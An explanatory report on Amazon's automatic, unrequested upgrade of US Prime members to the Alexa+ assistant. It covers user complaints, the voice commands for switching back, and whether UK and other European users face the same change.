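Many Americans got Alexa+ without choosing it, because Amazon upgraded Prime members automatically. These upgrades had begun by 30 December 2025 and continued in January 2026. Amazon told customers that the upgrade would take a few minutes and require no action. PiunikaWeb attributed the change to weak demand for the voluntary upgrade, but Amazon has not confirmed this and later reported that tens of millions of people had joined the American trial.

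Customers could not refuse the upgrade to Alexa+ in advance. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that many realised they had been upgraded only when Alexa sounded or behaved differently. The lack of consent drew more complaints than the assistant's performance, although people also objected to slow replies and failed simple requests, such as for Christmas songs. Others disliked the new voices or thought there were too many adverts.

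Most of these complaints come from Reddit, where people with a problem are more likely to post than people without one. They show which faults occur but not how many customers have them. Some users on the same forums liked the upgrade, and a few argued that criticism there was exaggerated. In July 2026, BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* still listed inaccuracies, chattiness and delays as common complaints, but noted that some complaints dated from the trial period.

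US customers can go back to the original Alexa by telling an Echo "Alexa, exit Alexa+", and can return later with "Alexa, enter Alexa+". According to Storyboard18, some people who left then received repeated messages encouraging them to rejoin.

Amazon does not appear to have moved existing UK users to Alexa+ in the same way. Pratt's guide says that Alexa+ is not replacing the standard assistant "at the moment" and that Amazon has not announced whether it will. UK users must still be invited or buy a new device to join the trial. Amazon could begin automatic upgrades before the trial ends, as it did in the US during Early Access.

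British customers who dislike Alexa+ can probably switch back to the original Alexa with the same phrase, though Amazon's published instructions for it come from the US. Thalberg was able to switch back during the German trial. In Italy, Sarda News' *Amazon, stop accesso gratuito alla versione di Alexa potenziata dall'Ai* (2026) reported in June that customers could keep the traditional assistant, which would remain in service. The oldest Echos can only use the original Alexa, which also gives Amazon a practical reason to keep it running in Britain.
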